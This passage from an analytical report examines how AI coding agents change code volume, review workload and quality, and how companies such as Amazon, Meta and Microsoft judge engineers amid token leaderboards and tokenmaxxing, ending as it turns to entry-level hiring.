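The 26% limit applies only while the human contribution stays fixed. Suppose again that AI triples the code, but that human effort also goes 50% further, perhaps because developers use the time they save on typing to check code. In the equal-weights example, output then rises by 82% instead of 24%. The extra effort alone would add only 16%, so the combined gain is about twice the sum of the separate gains. Once code is plentiful, anything that makes people's remaining work easier therefore has a large effect.

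Better models could do this by writing code that needs less checking, or by taking over some of the checking, combining and publishing. The earlier stages show signs of progress. Among developers who adopted Claude Code soon after its launch, the gain in commits rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 arrived in November 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues. Copilot's early users showed no such increase during 2022, when its underlying model did not change. This suggests the later gains came mostly from better models rather than practice. The study covers people who adopted agents no later than December 2025, so its figures don't capture what current models can do.

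Current models still leave work for people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Until one does, someone has to check which parts of a model's work are good enough, and that takes time even when most of them are.

AI companies may be the first to get past the limit, because they have the strongest models and their engineers use them constantly. In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.25 and fixed human effort, an eightfold increase in code would raise output by only 26%. METR researcher Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to the same figure and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers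 get done.

The two answers differ because they rest on different assumptions. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. One argument for a large gain is that engineers would have little reason to merge eight times as much code if hardly any of it helped them. But that argument is weaker when an agent does most of the work, because people will accept changes of very little value if they take almost no effort to make.

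Better evidence exists but is mostly confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal information about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR and Anthropic's researchers, who could see all of it, were still very uncertain how to interpret it.

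## Is the extra code any good, and who checks it?

Engineers at companies that adopt coding agents write more code, but their colleagues take longer to approve it and ask for changes almost twice as often. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found this pattern in data that follow the work from the first lines of code to the finished task, so it tests the review bottleneck more directly than counts of releases do.

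### Inside 718 companies

The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the activity of engineering teams. They cover about 300 million work events, such as commits, completed tasks and meetings, by 700,000 workers at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They also include firms' use of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

The two economists compared firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted it later or not at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one firm starts using agents and goes from 100 pull requests a week to 140, while a similar firm without agents goes from 100 to 115. The method attributes the additional 25 pull requests a week to agents. That is right only if both firms would have grown at the same pace without agents. Chen and Stratton find this plausible because a firm has to get security and legal approval and run a pilot before it adopts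 a tool, and the time this takes has little to do with how fast the firm is growing. A firm that hurried the approval because it had a big product to finish would still bias the result.

*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes the paper's revised November version, which covers 655 firms up to August 2026. "Assistants" in the table are tools that suggest code in the editor or answer questions in a chat.

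| Change after adoption | Assistants (August version) | Agents (August version) | Agents (November version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12%, not significant | +30% | +44% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% | – |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | small, not significant | small, not significant | +13.7%, borderline |
| Time to approve a pull request | – | +49% | +56.1% |
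| Comments per pull request | – | +35% | +38.6% |

Chen and Stratton found far smaller increases in code than the 741% that Demirer and colleagues found for agents working beside developers. The main reason is probably that Chen and Stratton count every engineer at an adopting firm, including those who never open the tool.

The economists counted a task as finished when the firm marked it as resolved in Jira, a program for assigning and tracking work, which happens once the code is in use. In the August version, the estimates for agents ruled out a rise of more than 12% in finished tasks. To check whether tasks had become bigger, the economists predicted how long an engineer would need for each one, and found no change. They also detected no effect on employment, although their estimate for engineers is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 13.8%.

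The November estimate of 13.7% is above the earlier upper bound. Five more months of data, with better models, may explain the difference, but so may the change in the set of firms. The study no longer supports the claim that agents leave finished work unchanged, though finished work still rose by less than a third as much as lines of code.

### Why pull requests wait longer

The table's August figures on review come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an article its publisher labels as AI-generated. These figures are consistent with the economists' own summary, which describes longer reviews, more revisions and more comments. According to the article, reviewers used to request changes on 13% of pull requests, and agents raised this share by 12 percentage points.

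Suppose a team used to open 100 pull requests a month, and reviewers returned 13 and accepted 87 without changes. With agents, the team opens 123, and reviewers return about 31 and accept about 92 without changes. The number accepted without changes has risen by only 6%. If reviewers read each returned pull request a second time, their work grows by 36%, from 113 readings to 154. These figures combine averages from many firms, so they are only a rough guide.

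Waiting times can grow much faster than the work itself. Suppose the reviewers can manage at most 160 readings a month, and pull requests arrive at random. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from submission to the end of a reading is

time = 1 / (capacity − demand)

With 113 readings to do, the wait is 1/47 of a month, or about three and a half hours in a month of 160 working hours. With 154, it is 1/6 of a month, or nearly 27 hours. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) reports a similar slowdown at the software company Assembled, where engineers felt much faster with agents but the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to over 16. The company merged only slightly more pull requests than before.

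Most firms in the Jellyfish data avoided anything so extreme, partly by moving people into review. In the November version, Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labor fell by 22.7% and review labor rose by 43.4%. Pull requests still waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer.

The reason reviewers return so much more is less clear. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI affects both how much code people produce and how good each piece is, and either can burden reviewers. Pull requests did not get significantly bigger, so size alone does not explain the returns. Pipeline Mag concludes that the drafts are worse, but reviewers may also have become stricter. A junior engineer told the economists that after AI-generated code caused outages, the engineer's company began requiring a senior engineer to approve such code. Only one person could approve changes to the junior engineer's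 project, and that person looked at the work about once a week. This is one of 21 interviews, but such a rule would produce longer waits and more requests for changes even if the code had not gotten worse.

Companies can't solve the problem quickly by hiring. Woodruff points out that 82.8% of reviews in the data came from someone who already knew the code, so the limit is how many people understand each part of the system, and new engineers have to learn it first. In Chen and Stratton's simulation of the next five years, output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Nobody can forecast AI tools precisely that far ahead, so the useful result is the size of the gap between the two scenarios.

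The findings have also changed quickly. In January 2026, when the economists had only a preliminary version, Jellyfish wrote that pull requests were moving through the process faster and that code quality did not seem to be suffering.

### Is the code worse?

Code that works today can still be bad. It can have defects that make it do the wrong thing in some situations, or security flaws that let an attacker misuse it. It can be hard to maintain, so that a change that should take a day takes the next person a week. It can also contain duplication, where the same code appears in several places and someone who fixes one copy leaves the others broken.

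The November version of Chen and Stratton's paper is fairly reassuring about defects. The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents, and the estimated change was slightly below zero. Woodruff had argued days earlier that teams with AI "ship more and what they ship breaks more", but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper. He still cautions that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug report counts don't measure outages.

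The bug reports also describe code that has already been reviewed. Woodruff's interpretation is that drafts got worse but the number of bugs held steady because reviewers caught the extra mistakes. If so, an employer who saw the steady number and cut back on review could end up with more bugs.

Some reports describe such surprises, but they prove little about how common the surprises are. The Pragmatic Engineer cites a Financial Times story that Amazon's online store called in a large group of engineers after a series of outages, some of which the company's coding agent, Kiro, may have caused. According to Pipeline Mag, Spotify argues that agent-written pull requests are no riskier since, it says, its engineers redo no more work than before.

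The most widely cited industry survey comes from Google's DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) team. Scientific American reports that 90% of the nearly 5,000 technology professionals in DORA's 2025 survey used AI at work, and more than 80% said it made them more productive. Those self-assessments may be wrong, since METR's developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. DORA also found that about 40% of teams combine fast delivery with stable software, according to *The bottleneck AI coding assistants moved rather than removed*. Teams can therefore work quickly without making their software less reliable, but the figure doesn't measure what AI contributed to either speed or stability.

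CircleCI, which sells a service that automatically builds and tests code, analyzed 28 million runs of that service, according to O'Reilly. The number of runs was up 59%, but for the median team, activity on the main branch, the shared version of the code, was down 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest share in five years. The low success rate is weaker evidence of a problem than the fall in main-branch activity, because agents often run the tests, read the error and try again, and each failed attempt lowers the rate without doing any harm.

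There is much less evidence on security. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) notes that some controlled studies found no significant increase in vulnerabilities when people wrote code with AI assistants. These results are weak evidence about agents, and serious flaws are rare enough that an experiment can easily miss a difference. If one in 200 changes made without AI and one in 100 made with it introduced a serious flaw, researchers would need about 4,700 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

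The evidence on maintainability conflicts. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) followed open-source projects month by month after their first pull request from an agent, and compared them with similar projects. Warnings from static analysis tools, which look for suspicious patterns without running the code, rose about 18%. Cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose about 39%. In the projects that adopted Cursor, the burst of extra output faded within months, but the study of them found lasting increases of 30% in warnings and 41% in complexity, according to *A Few Pages of Markdown*. The added complexity then slowed the projects down.

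Bigger programs tend to have more warnings, so growth could explain part of these increases. But it can't easily explain all of them, because projects that already used AI in their editors gained little or no lasting speed from agents, and their warnings and complexity still rose.

A randomized trial, *Echoes of AI* (2025), did not find the harm that these scores suggest. Developers changed a program with or without an AI assistant, and other developers then extended the result without AI. There was no reliable difference in how efficiently the second group extended the AI-assisted and unassisted code. Code from habitual AI users even seemed slightly better afterwards, apparently because they used their tools to tidy it up.

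Both studies may be right. The trial tested assistants, while the open-source projects let agents write whole changes. A complexity score is also only a proxy for the trouble code causes. The trial measured that trouble directly, but over a much shorter time.

In the trial, the quality of the second group's code depended more on whether a proficient Java programmer had written the original code than on whether AI had helped. So AI-assisted code can still reflect its author's skill, but mainly to a colleague who has to build on it later. A recruiter who only glances at the finished program may not see that skill.

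Good evidence on code duplication is hard to find. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* measured duplication but lists only warnings and complexity as lasting problems, so any effect on duplication was probably smaller or less certain.

Teams can apparently limit the loss of quality after adopting agents. *A Few Pages of Markdown* links written instructions for agents, stored alongside a project's code, to a smaller loss. However, teams that write such instructions may be more careful in general.

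### Can AI check the code too?

If an agent can write a change in minutes, another agent can review it just as quickly, which might remove the review bottleneck. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, in which 47% said their organizations already have coding agents review code the same agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and only 14% said their organizations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated changes.

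In the same survey, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The sponsor was CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that a survey for Undo, which sells tools for finding the causes of failures, concluded that the main bottleneck had moved to debugging, understanding code and maintenance. Both surveys identified a problem that their sponsor sells tools to address. Chen and Stratton's evidence for a review bottleneck is much stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

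AI reviewers are now common. *Agentic Code Review* reports that GitHub's Copilot has carried out more than 60 million reviews and that an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on GitHub. In the August version of Chen and Stratton's data, nearly 80% of firms had used AI review tools, but the tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests. They wrote 23.3% of all review comments. These shares imply that AI tools left about twice as many comments on each pull request they reviewed as the average pull request received from all reviewers, human and AI.

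This complicates the finding that comments rose by 35%. If the economists' count includes comments from AI tools, and they make up 23.3% of the new total, then comments by people rose by only about 4% (1.35 × 0.767 = 1.04). Most of the extra comments would then come from software, and a person would have to read them and decide which matter. That fits Tunc's finding that an AI reviewer, on balance, added to the work of maintainers in open-source projects.

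Vendors' own figures look better only if one doesn't multiply them out. Jellyfish compared 18 of its engineers who used Bugbot, an AI reviewer, with 54 who did not, over 53 days in early 2026.

| | Bugbot users | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer | 38.2 | 18.4 |
| Average size in lines | 268 | 1,481 |
| Lines per developer (first row × second row) | about 10,200 | about 27,300 |
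| Share with changes requested | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Median time from start to merge | 17.8 hours | 5.5 hours |

Jellyfish presents this as twice the throughput, and acknowledges that the engineers who chose Bugbot may differ from the rest. But Bugbot users submitted less than half as much code, in much smaller pieces, and each piece took three times as long to merge. Small changes are easier to review, so this may be a good way to work, though it isn't evidence that an AI reviewer doubles what a team gets done.

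The most important question about AI reviewers is which faults they find, but there is less evidence on that than on how many companies use them. The scan of curl described earlier gives some idea. Of 45 supposed vulnerabilities, 41 were real faults, which would be an excellent record for a human reviewer. But only five were vulnerabilities, so the tool was much better at finding faults than at judging their severity. One of its proposed fixes would have created the flaw it described.

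DataFusion's maintainers complain about another kind of fault, working code that solves the wrong problem. No reviewer, human or model, can see this from the code alone. A model could do better with access to the project's plans and past arguments, but many of those exist only in people's heads.

A low number of comments is hard to interpret too. Pipeline Mag mentions that the investment company Wealthfront paid for an AI reviewer that left no comments on most pull requests. That is the right result if the changes were good, but the company can't tell whether they were without checking some of them by other means.

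An agent that reviews its own code may also repeat its mistakes. Suppose an agent leaves ten faults in its code and a first reviewer catches six. A second reviewer who also catches 60%, independently of the first, would catch 2.4 of the remaining four on average, while one who misses exactly the same faults as the first would catch none. Two copies of one model probably fall somewhere in between. If the model misread the request when writing the code, it may well misread it the same way when checking, so a different model or a person is a better reviewer.

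An AI reviewer relieves the bottleneck only if it replaces some human reading. One that only leaves comments for a person to consider may even make the bottleneck worse. Assembled therefore built a reviewer that approves low-risk pull requests automatically, and Wang calls the early results very promising. Its success depends on sorting the changes correctly, because a bug in a change labeled low-risk reaches users without anyone having read the code. Woodruff worries that managers under pressure to speed up review will keep broadening what counts as low risk. A shorter time to approval wouldn't show that review had improved, since approval would also get faster if people stopped reviewing.

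The bottleneck does not seem to be easing so far. In Chen and Stratton's data, approvals took 49% longer in the version ending in March 2026 and 56.1% longer in the version ending in August, although more finished work was getting through. The firms in the two versions differ, and models have improved since August. If AI reviewers begin to replace human reading on a large scale, the first sign should be a smaller increase in approval time without a rise in bugs.

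### Recognizing a good reviewer

LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026) concludes that evaluating code has replaced writing it as a developer's primary skill. The evidence on review supports at least a weaker claim, that an engineer who can find the fault in a plausible change becomes more valuable when drafts are plentiful and checking them is the slow step.

An engineer who is good at catching faults in review is also hard to spot in the records. A programmer who writes a feature leaves commits under their name, but when a reviewer prevents an outage, there is no outage to point to, and the faulty lines never appear in the finished program.

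Suppose 10 of 100 pull requests contain a serious fault. A reviewer who approves everything makes the right decision 90 times. A careful reviewer who catches seven of the ten faults but wrongly objects to five good changes is right 92 times. Their accuracy is almost the same, but the first reviewer lets ten faults through and the second lets through only three. The careless reviewer may even look better in the activity log, with 100 approvals and no delays.

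An employer could test the skill directly by planting faults in code and counting how many a candidate finds and how many false alarms they raise. Old pull requests that passed review and later caused trouble would be good material, because they contain faults that real reviewers missed. The employer would need to validate the test, like any other, against how people later perform in the job.

A review exercise also has to work for candidates who use AI. GitLab's working group estimated that AI assistants can find at least 90% of the common problems in its existing exercise, which may leave little to tell candidates apart. If a model finds eight of ten planted faults, every candidate can report those eight, and only the other two can separate them. If one candidate would catch 70% of the faults the model misses and another would catch 40%, the stronger one scores higher only about 56% of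 the time, and the rest are ties or reversals. With ten faults that the model misses, the stronger candidate would score higher almost 90% of the time. Finding ten such faults takes an experienced engineer a good deal of work, and the employer has to check them again whenever a better model comes out.

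## How are engineers judged at work when output is cheap?

Unlike an interviewer, a manager can watch an engineer work for months, yet companies often judge engineers by counting commits, pull requests or lines of code. In 2026 several large technology companies also began tracking each employee's AI use, and some employees inflated their numbers. Amazon and Microsoft now tell their engineers that results matter more. Results are harder to fake than activity, but they take longer to appear and are rarely one person's work.

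### Why managers count activity

*An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a memo to Amazon's engineers, explains why the company sometimes counted inputs, such as AI use, or throughput, such as code changes and reviews. Long-term outcomes are the best thing to measure, but they take time to appear and are hard to separate from other influences. If an engineer improves a shop's search page in March, sales in December also depend on prices, advertising and the economy, whereas the number of pull requests is available every week.

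Such counts lose their value as measures once people gain by raising them. This is Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*).

Suppose that 50 of 100 engineers at a company deliver a lot. Of those 50, 40 use AI heavily, compared with 10 of the other 50. A manager who assumes that a heavy user delivers a lot is right 80% of the time. The company then starts ranking people by AI use, and 30 of the 40 light users who deliver less set agents to work on pointless tasks. There are now 80 heavy users, of whom 40 deliver a lot, so the manager's assumption is right only half the time.

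Terkowitz writes that AI use correlates well with the outputs that matter, and expects this to continue for some time. That may be true, but the reason may be that busy engineers use AI more, as in the Microsoft study. The correlation could also disappear if usage began to affect careers, as in the example.

Rewarding a count can harm the rest of the job too. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a larger reward for the measured task leads the worker to neglect the others. The employer may then do best to pay a fixed wage, even if it can measure that task perfectly. In one of their examples, paying teachers by test scores could lead them to neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking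 in their pupils.

Suppose an hour of coding earns an engineer one unit of credit and an hour of review earns none. An engineer who spends an hour reviewing a colleague's work gives up one unit. If AI raises coding to five units an hour, the same hour of review means giving up five.

A company could respond by making each unit worth a fifth as much. But AI also creates more code to review. Suppose each unit takes 20 minutes to review and everyone works 40 hours a week.

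| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Credit lost per hour of review | 1 | 5 |
| Hours of review each engineer must do to keep up | 10 | 25 |
| Weekly credit for an engineer who does this share | 30 | 75 |
| Weekly credit for an engineer who only codes | 40 | 200 |

Before AI, an engineer who skipped reviewing others' code got a third more credit than a colleague who did a fair share of it. With AI, that engineer gets 2.7 times as much credit as the colleague, regardless of how the company values each unit of output. Counting reviews as well would help only if reviewers read what they approve.

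### The token leaderboards

AI companies measure use in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Early in 2026, employees at several companies could see who used the most tokens.

The best-known ranking was Claudeonomics, built by a Meta employee, which listed the top 250 users by token use among more than 85,000 staff. Munis (2026) reports in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per employee. The top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average, which could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. Engineers at Meta told Gergely, in *The Pulse*, that the top users were producing throwaway work and that anyone who read their prompts could see this.

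The board closed in April, two days after the press reported on it. According to its closing notice, the reason was that its data had been shared outside the company, and Meta said the employee had taken it down without being asked. LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026) instead attributes the closure to Meta's concern about rewarding consumption. The notice is more direct evidence, though embarrassment about waste may also have contributed.

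Amazon's KiroRank leaderboard scored staff on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI coding platform. Some employees had agents perform unnecessary tasks to raise their rank, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. Amazon closed the leaderboard in May. According to 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated*, Amazon said it had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use, but employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, partly confirmed this. According to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, he told staff that the leaderboard had "good intentions" but had led employees to inflate their use at Amazon's expense.

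Employees and the company also disagreed about whether AI use affected reviews. According to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*, Amazon said it did not track use as a performance metric and described KiroRank as an unapproved, employee-built trial. But one employee told 404 Media of cheating after management complained that they weren't using AI enough, and others told the Financial Times they believed managers were watching. Both accounts can be true, because a manager who sees the numbers may think less of a light user even if AI use is not a formal review criterion. Amazon also had a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week.

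Microsoft has had a token dashboard since January 2026. Gergely reports that its top five included very senior engineers who had previously written little code, and its top 20 included vice presidents who spent most of the day in meetings. They may have been running agents on useful work, but no one could tell from their rank. A newer engineer, worried about job security, admitted asking AI questions the documentation already answered and having it prototype features the engineer never meant to build.

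Microsoft changed its approach mainly by limiting spending on AI. TNW's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets* (2026) reports that executive vice president Jay Parikh wrote in an email that "tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for". Each division now has a token budget, and a cheaper model is the default. LeadDev lists Microsoft among the companies that dropped or scaled back their leaderboards, but employees can still track their own use on a dashboard.

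Setting an expected minimum can push up AI spending, just as a ranking can. A Salesforce engineer told Gergely about a tool that displayed each person's AI spending next to an expected minimum, which was then $170 a month across two products. Another tool showed what colleagues had spent, and many developers aimed slightly above the average. If everyone spent 5% more than the previous month's average, spending would rise by about 80% in a year, even if the amount of work stayed the same.

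Rankings by token use may still have helped at first by giving people who had never tried an agent a reason to start. Shopify built a token leaderboard in 2025 and later renamed it a usage dashboard to discourage competition. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, talks to the heaviest users about what they are building, which would probably expose pointless use. In LeadDev's survey, 58% of respondents said their organization measured AI's impact by token use, but only 19% considered tokenmaxxing effective. Ankit Jain, founder of The Hangar, told LeadDev that the mistake was judging performance by a number suited to getting people started.

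### What formal reviews ask for now

Meta went further than Amazon by making AI part of its reviews. In November 2025 its head of people, Janelle Gale, announced that reviews would cover employees' "AI-driven impact" from 2026, according to HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025). Reports differ on what Meta will measure. Abdullahi (2026), in *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews*, writes that Meta grades how well people use AI, while heise online's *Meta ties employee performance to AI usage* describes a plan to measure how much they use it. If Meta measures the amount of use, an engineer who saves a team a month of work with one well-chosen prompt would still score badly.

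Meta also increased bonuses for its top performers. Mediaweek's *Meta revamps reviews with bigger bonuses for top staff* (2026) describes Checkpoint, a new system due to start in mid-2026 that has four ratings, each with its own bonus multiplier. Oneindia reports that about 70% of employees should receive an "Excellent" rating and 115% of their normal bonus. Those who need improvement get 50%, and those who don't meet expectations get nothing. A special award for extraordinary results pays 300%. For an engineer with a normal bonus of $30,000, the award is worth $90,000, compared with $34,500 for an "Excellent" rating.

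Meta says the system puts more weight on outcomes. Holmström and Milgrom's result suggests that bonus differences this large are safe only if raters can see most of the job. If raters notice new features more readily than careful reviews, a bigger bonus gives engineers more reason to neglect reviews.

Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), a Chinese article about token rankings, reports that 26 employees sued Meta after it laid off nearly 8,000 people in May. They allege that Meta considered token use and AI activity in choosing whom to lay off, and that it kept counting during sick and maternity leave, which lowered their scores. Whether or not this happened at Meta, any count of activity that ignores time away from work risks penalizing people who take leave.

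Amazon now requires corporate employees to list three to five accomplishments for their performance reviews, according to Fortune's *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* (2026). These can be projects, goals or improvements to how a team works. Fortune's *Amazon demands proof of productivity from employees asking for list of accomplishments* (2026) quotes internal guidance that invites employees to include risks that didn't pay off. Crediting only successes would give employees good reason to choose easy projects.

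In October 2026, Amazon also revised its expectations of software engineers to focus on their impact on customers, the business and their teams. Its senior engineers had expected any definition of good AI practice to look outdated within a year. Amazon still counts AI use, however. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* that, in the accompanying memo, Amazon tells managers to find out why the lightest users use so little AI and whether the heaviest users' output is rising in line with their use. If AI doesn't help with an engineer's work, Amazon considers that "a finding, not a failing" and expects the engineer to document the reasons.

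Using the counts to decide whom to talk to is more defensible than ranking people by them. But the memo also says it is appropriate for engineers to consider the counts when thinking about their careers. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, points out that the memo leaves unclear whether the counts affect formal reviews or promotions. Engineers who can't tell may inflate their numbers to be safe.

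Amazon's Ring and Blink, which make home cameras and doorbells, are merging engineers, project managers and others into a single role called Builder. *AI Turns Engineers and Project Managers into 'Builders'* quotes the internal memo, which defines success by the "scope and magnitude of the customer value you create". By that definition, an engineer no longer succeeds by completing a badly chosen task well, but someone still has to estimate how much value the work creates for customers.

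### What else could managers use?

Scott Wu, head of Cognition, proposed ranking people by output instead of tokens (Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*). Cognition sells a coding agent, so it benefits when customers value output. Counting lines or pull requests would again reward volume, so the alternatives have to measure whether the work is good.

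| Measure | What it captures | How people can game it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered outcomes | Whether the work helped customers or the business | Choose safe, visible projects and claim others' work | Mostly from whole firms, too coarse to rank individuals |
| Peer judgment | Help, design advice and reliability | Trade praise and seek popularity | Single ratings are unreliable, but averages are better |
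| Review quality | Faults caught before release | Leave trivial or AI-written comments | Good evidence that review limits output, little on scoring reviewers |
| Incident records | Serious failures and how people handled them | Hide failures and avoid risky systems | Failures are too rare to compare most individuals |
| Team-level measures | How well coding, review and release work together | Split changes and let others do the work | DORA surveys compare teams, not individuals |

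Delivered outcomes come closest to what the company wants, but they depend heavily on luck. Suppose two engineers each complete four projects a year, and each project has a 60% chance of success for the better engineer and 40% for the other. The better one will have more successes in only 59% of years, the two will tie in 23%, and the weaker one will have more in 17%. A manager comparing two people has far less data than Chen and Stratton, whose estimate of the effect of agents on finished tasks was imprecise even with data from hundreds of firms.

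Colleagues notice work that leaves no record, such as unblocking a teammate or talking someone out of a bad design, but their opinions of the same person vary a lot. *Comparative Analysis of the Reliability of Job Performance Ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) found that two peers' ratings of the same person correlated at only 0.42 on average, compared with 0.52 for two supervisors. If peers' errors are independent, the average of four peer ratings would correlate at about 0.74 with the average of another four. Averaging doesn't remove errors that peers share, such as overrating a charming colleague.

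Peer judgment also takes time. Oneindia reports that Meta's employees spent over 330,000 hours giving feedback in each review cycle, or about four hours per person, and that managers spent nearly 80 hours a year on reviews. Employees can now have a model draft the feedback, but several polished paragraphs may contain less information than one blunt sentence. A manager could learn more by asking a colleague to name one decision the engineer changed and explain what would have happened otherwise.

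Code review has become more valuable as drafts have multiplied, but counting comments or approvals doesn't identify good reviewers. Managers could read a random sample of each person's reviews and check whether that person pointed out the faults that later caused problems. Jain, a founder, suggests that companies track how much human time each change takes to review and how often people undo or rewrite AI-written work. LeadDev cites no study of how well these measures work. Review time also falls when reviewers stop reading, so it is useful only alongside a measure of what they miss.

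Incident records matter because careless use of AI can cause outages. An engineer at Meta told Gergely that some serious incidents there seemed to have this cause. But the records are probably more useful for learning what went wrong than for ranking people. A year without incidents is weak evidence that an engineer is careful. If careful engineers cause an incident once every two years on average, careless ones cause one once a year, and incidents occur at random, then 61% of careful engineers and 37% of careless ones will have a clean record in any given year. People who maintain old, fragile systems will also have more incidents than people who work on new ones, and punishing them for it would encourage everyone to avoid that work and report fewer problems.

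Team-level measures reduce the conflict between coding and review, because a team gets no credit for code that waits in a queue. Jain also recommends measuring the performance of the whole system instead of individual productivity, as DORA's frameworks do. Team-level measures can still mislead. If five of a team's 100 changes cause failures, its failure rate is 5%. The team could split every change in two without making anything safer and report five failures in 200, or 2.5%.

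It is also hard to judge engineers by their team's result. If eight people share a bonus equally, an engineer whose extra work adds $800 to it receives only $100, so some will leave the extra work to others. The result also depends on the team's tools and processes. Harvey (2026), in *AI is an Amplifier*, draws on DORA's research to argue that AI can magnify a team's problems as well as its strengths. A skilled engineer on a team with poor tests and slow approvals may therefore look worse than an ordinary one on a team with good tools.

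Companies can combine these measures so that gaming one shows up in another. A team that reports more finished work, less review time and no rise in failures has probably improved. If failures rise too, it has probably cut corners. To judge an individual engineer, a manager would still have to look at particular pieces of work.

### Who gets the credit for an agent's work?

Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive as a result. If so, the engineer costs twice as much and produces 2.5 to 5 times as much per dollar. But his account doesn't show how much of the gain came from the engineer's skill and how much from the token budget.

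Some engineers can spend far more on AI than others. In a small sample of Microsoft employees, median spending on AI was about $300 a month, while some spent $10,000 to $28,000, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000*. Uber has capped each employee's token spending at $1,500 a month. A manager who compares two engineers' output without asking how much each could spend will partly mistake a bigger budget for greater ability.

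Dividing credit among people is also hard. Suppose one engineer designs a feature, an agent writes it, and a second engineer finds a flaw that would have made it useless. If either engineer had been missing, the company would have had no useful feature. If a person's credit is the value that would have been lost without them, each engineer gets 100%, and the total is 200%. No formula can work out each person's true share from the finished feature, because they produced its value together.

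Managers can still ask what each person decided. At Meta, colleagues could read the prompts behind an agent's work, and such a record may show whether an engineer set a clear goal, noticed a mistake or accepted the first answer. Reading it takes time, and engineers will write prompts with managers in mind once they know that managers read them. The record also leaves out much of what good engineers do, such as persuading the team not to build a feature, which may leave no prompts, commits or pull request.

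## What does the change mean for programmers without a track record?

A manager who doubts an engineer's output can review months of that person's work, but someone applying for a first programming job has no such history. Beginners therefore depended most on the signals that AI has made easy to produce, such as a polished project or a good take-home test. These once let an unknown applicant compete with someone who had five years of experience. If employers stop trusting them, they rely instead on previous jobs, referrals and degrees, and many beginners have only a degree.

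Employers have been hiring fewer young people into jobs like programming since late 2022, but the loss of effort as a signal of skill is only one possible reason. Another is that AI now does the tasks that juniors used to do. Hiring also slowed across the US economy after interest rates rose in 2022.

### How a broken test hurts beginners

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good beginner is worth 60 more to an employer than their salary, and a bad one 40 less. Half of all beginners are good, but among those who pass an effective test the share is 80%. Hiring one of them gains the employer 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 40 = 40 on average. An experienced engineer with a solid record is also 80% likely to be good and does the same work, but asks for 20 more in salary, so the average gain is only 20.

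| | Average gain from a beginner | Average gain from an experienced engineer | Who gets the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test works | 40 | 20 | beginner |
| The test no longer works | 10 | 20 | experienced engineer |
| The test works, but AI makes a beginner's work worth 30 less | 10 | 20 | experienced engineer |

Employment figures can't distinguish the last two rows. The rows differ only for a beginner who can prove their skill in another way, such as an internship that makes the employer 80% sure they are skilled. If the problem is that the usual test of skill no longer works, this beginner is worth 40 again and gets the job. If the problem is that AI does the beginner's work, they are still worth only 10.

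High interest rates can hurt beginners even without AI, because when companies stop hiring, experienced engineers mostly keep their jobs while beginners can't get a first one.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

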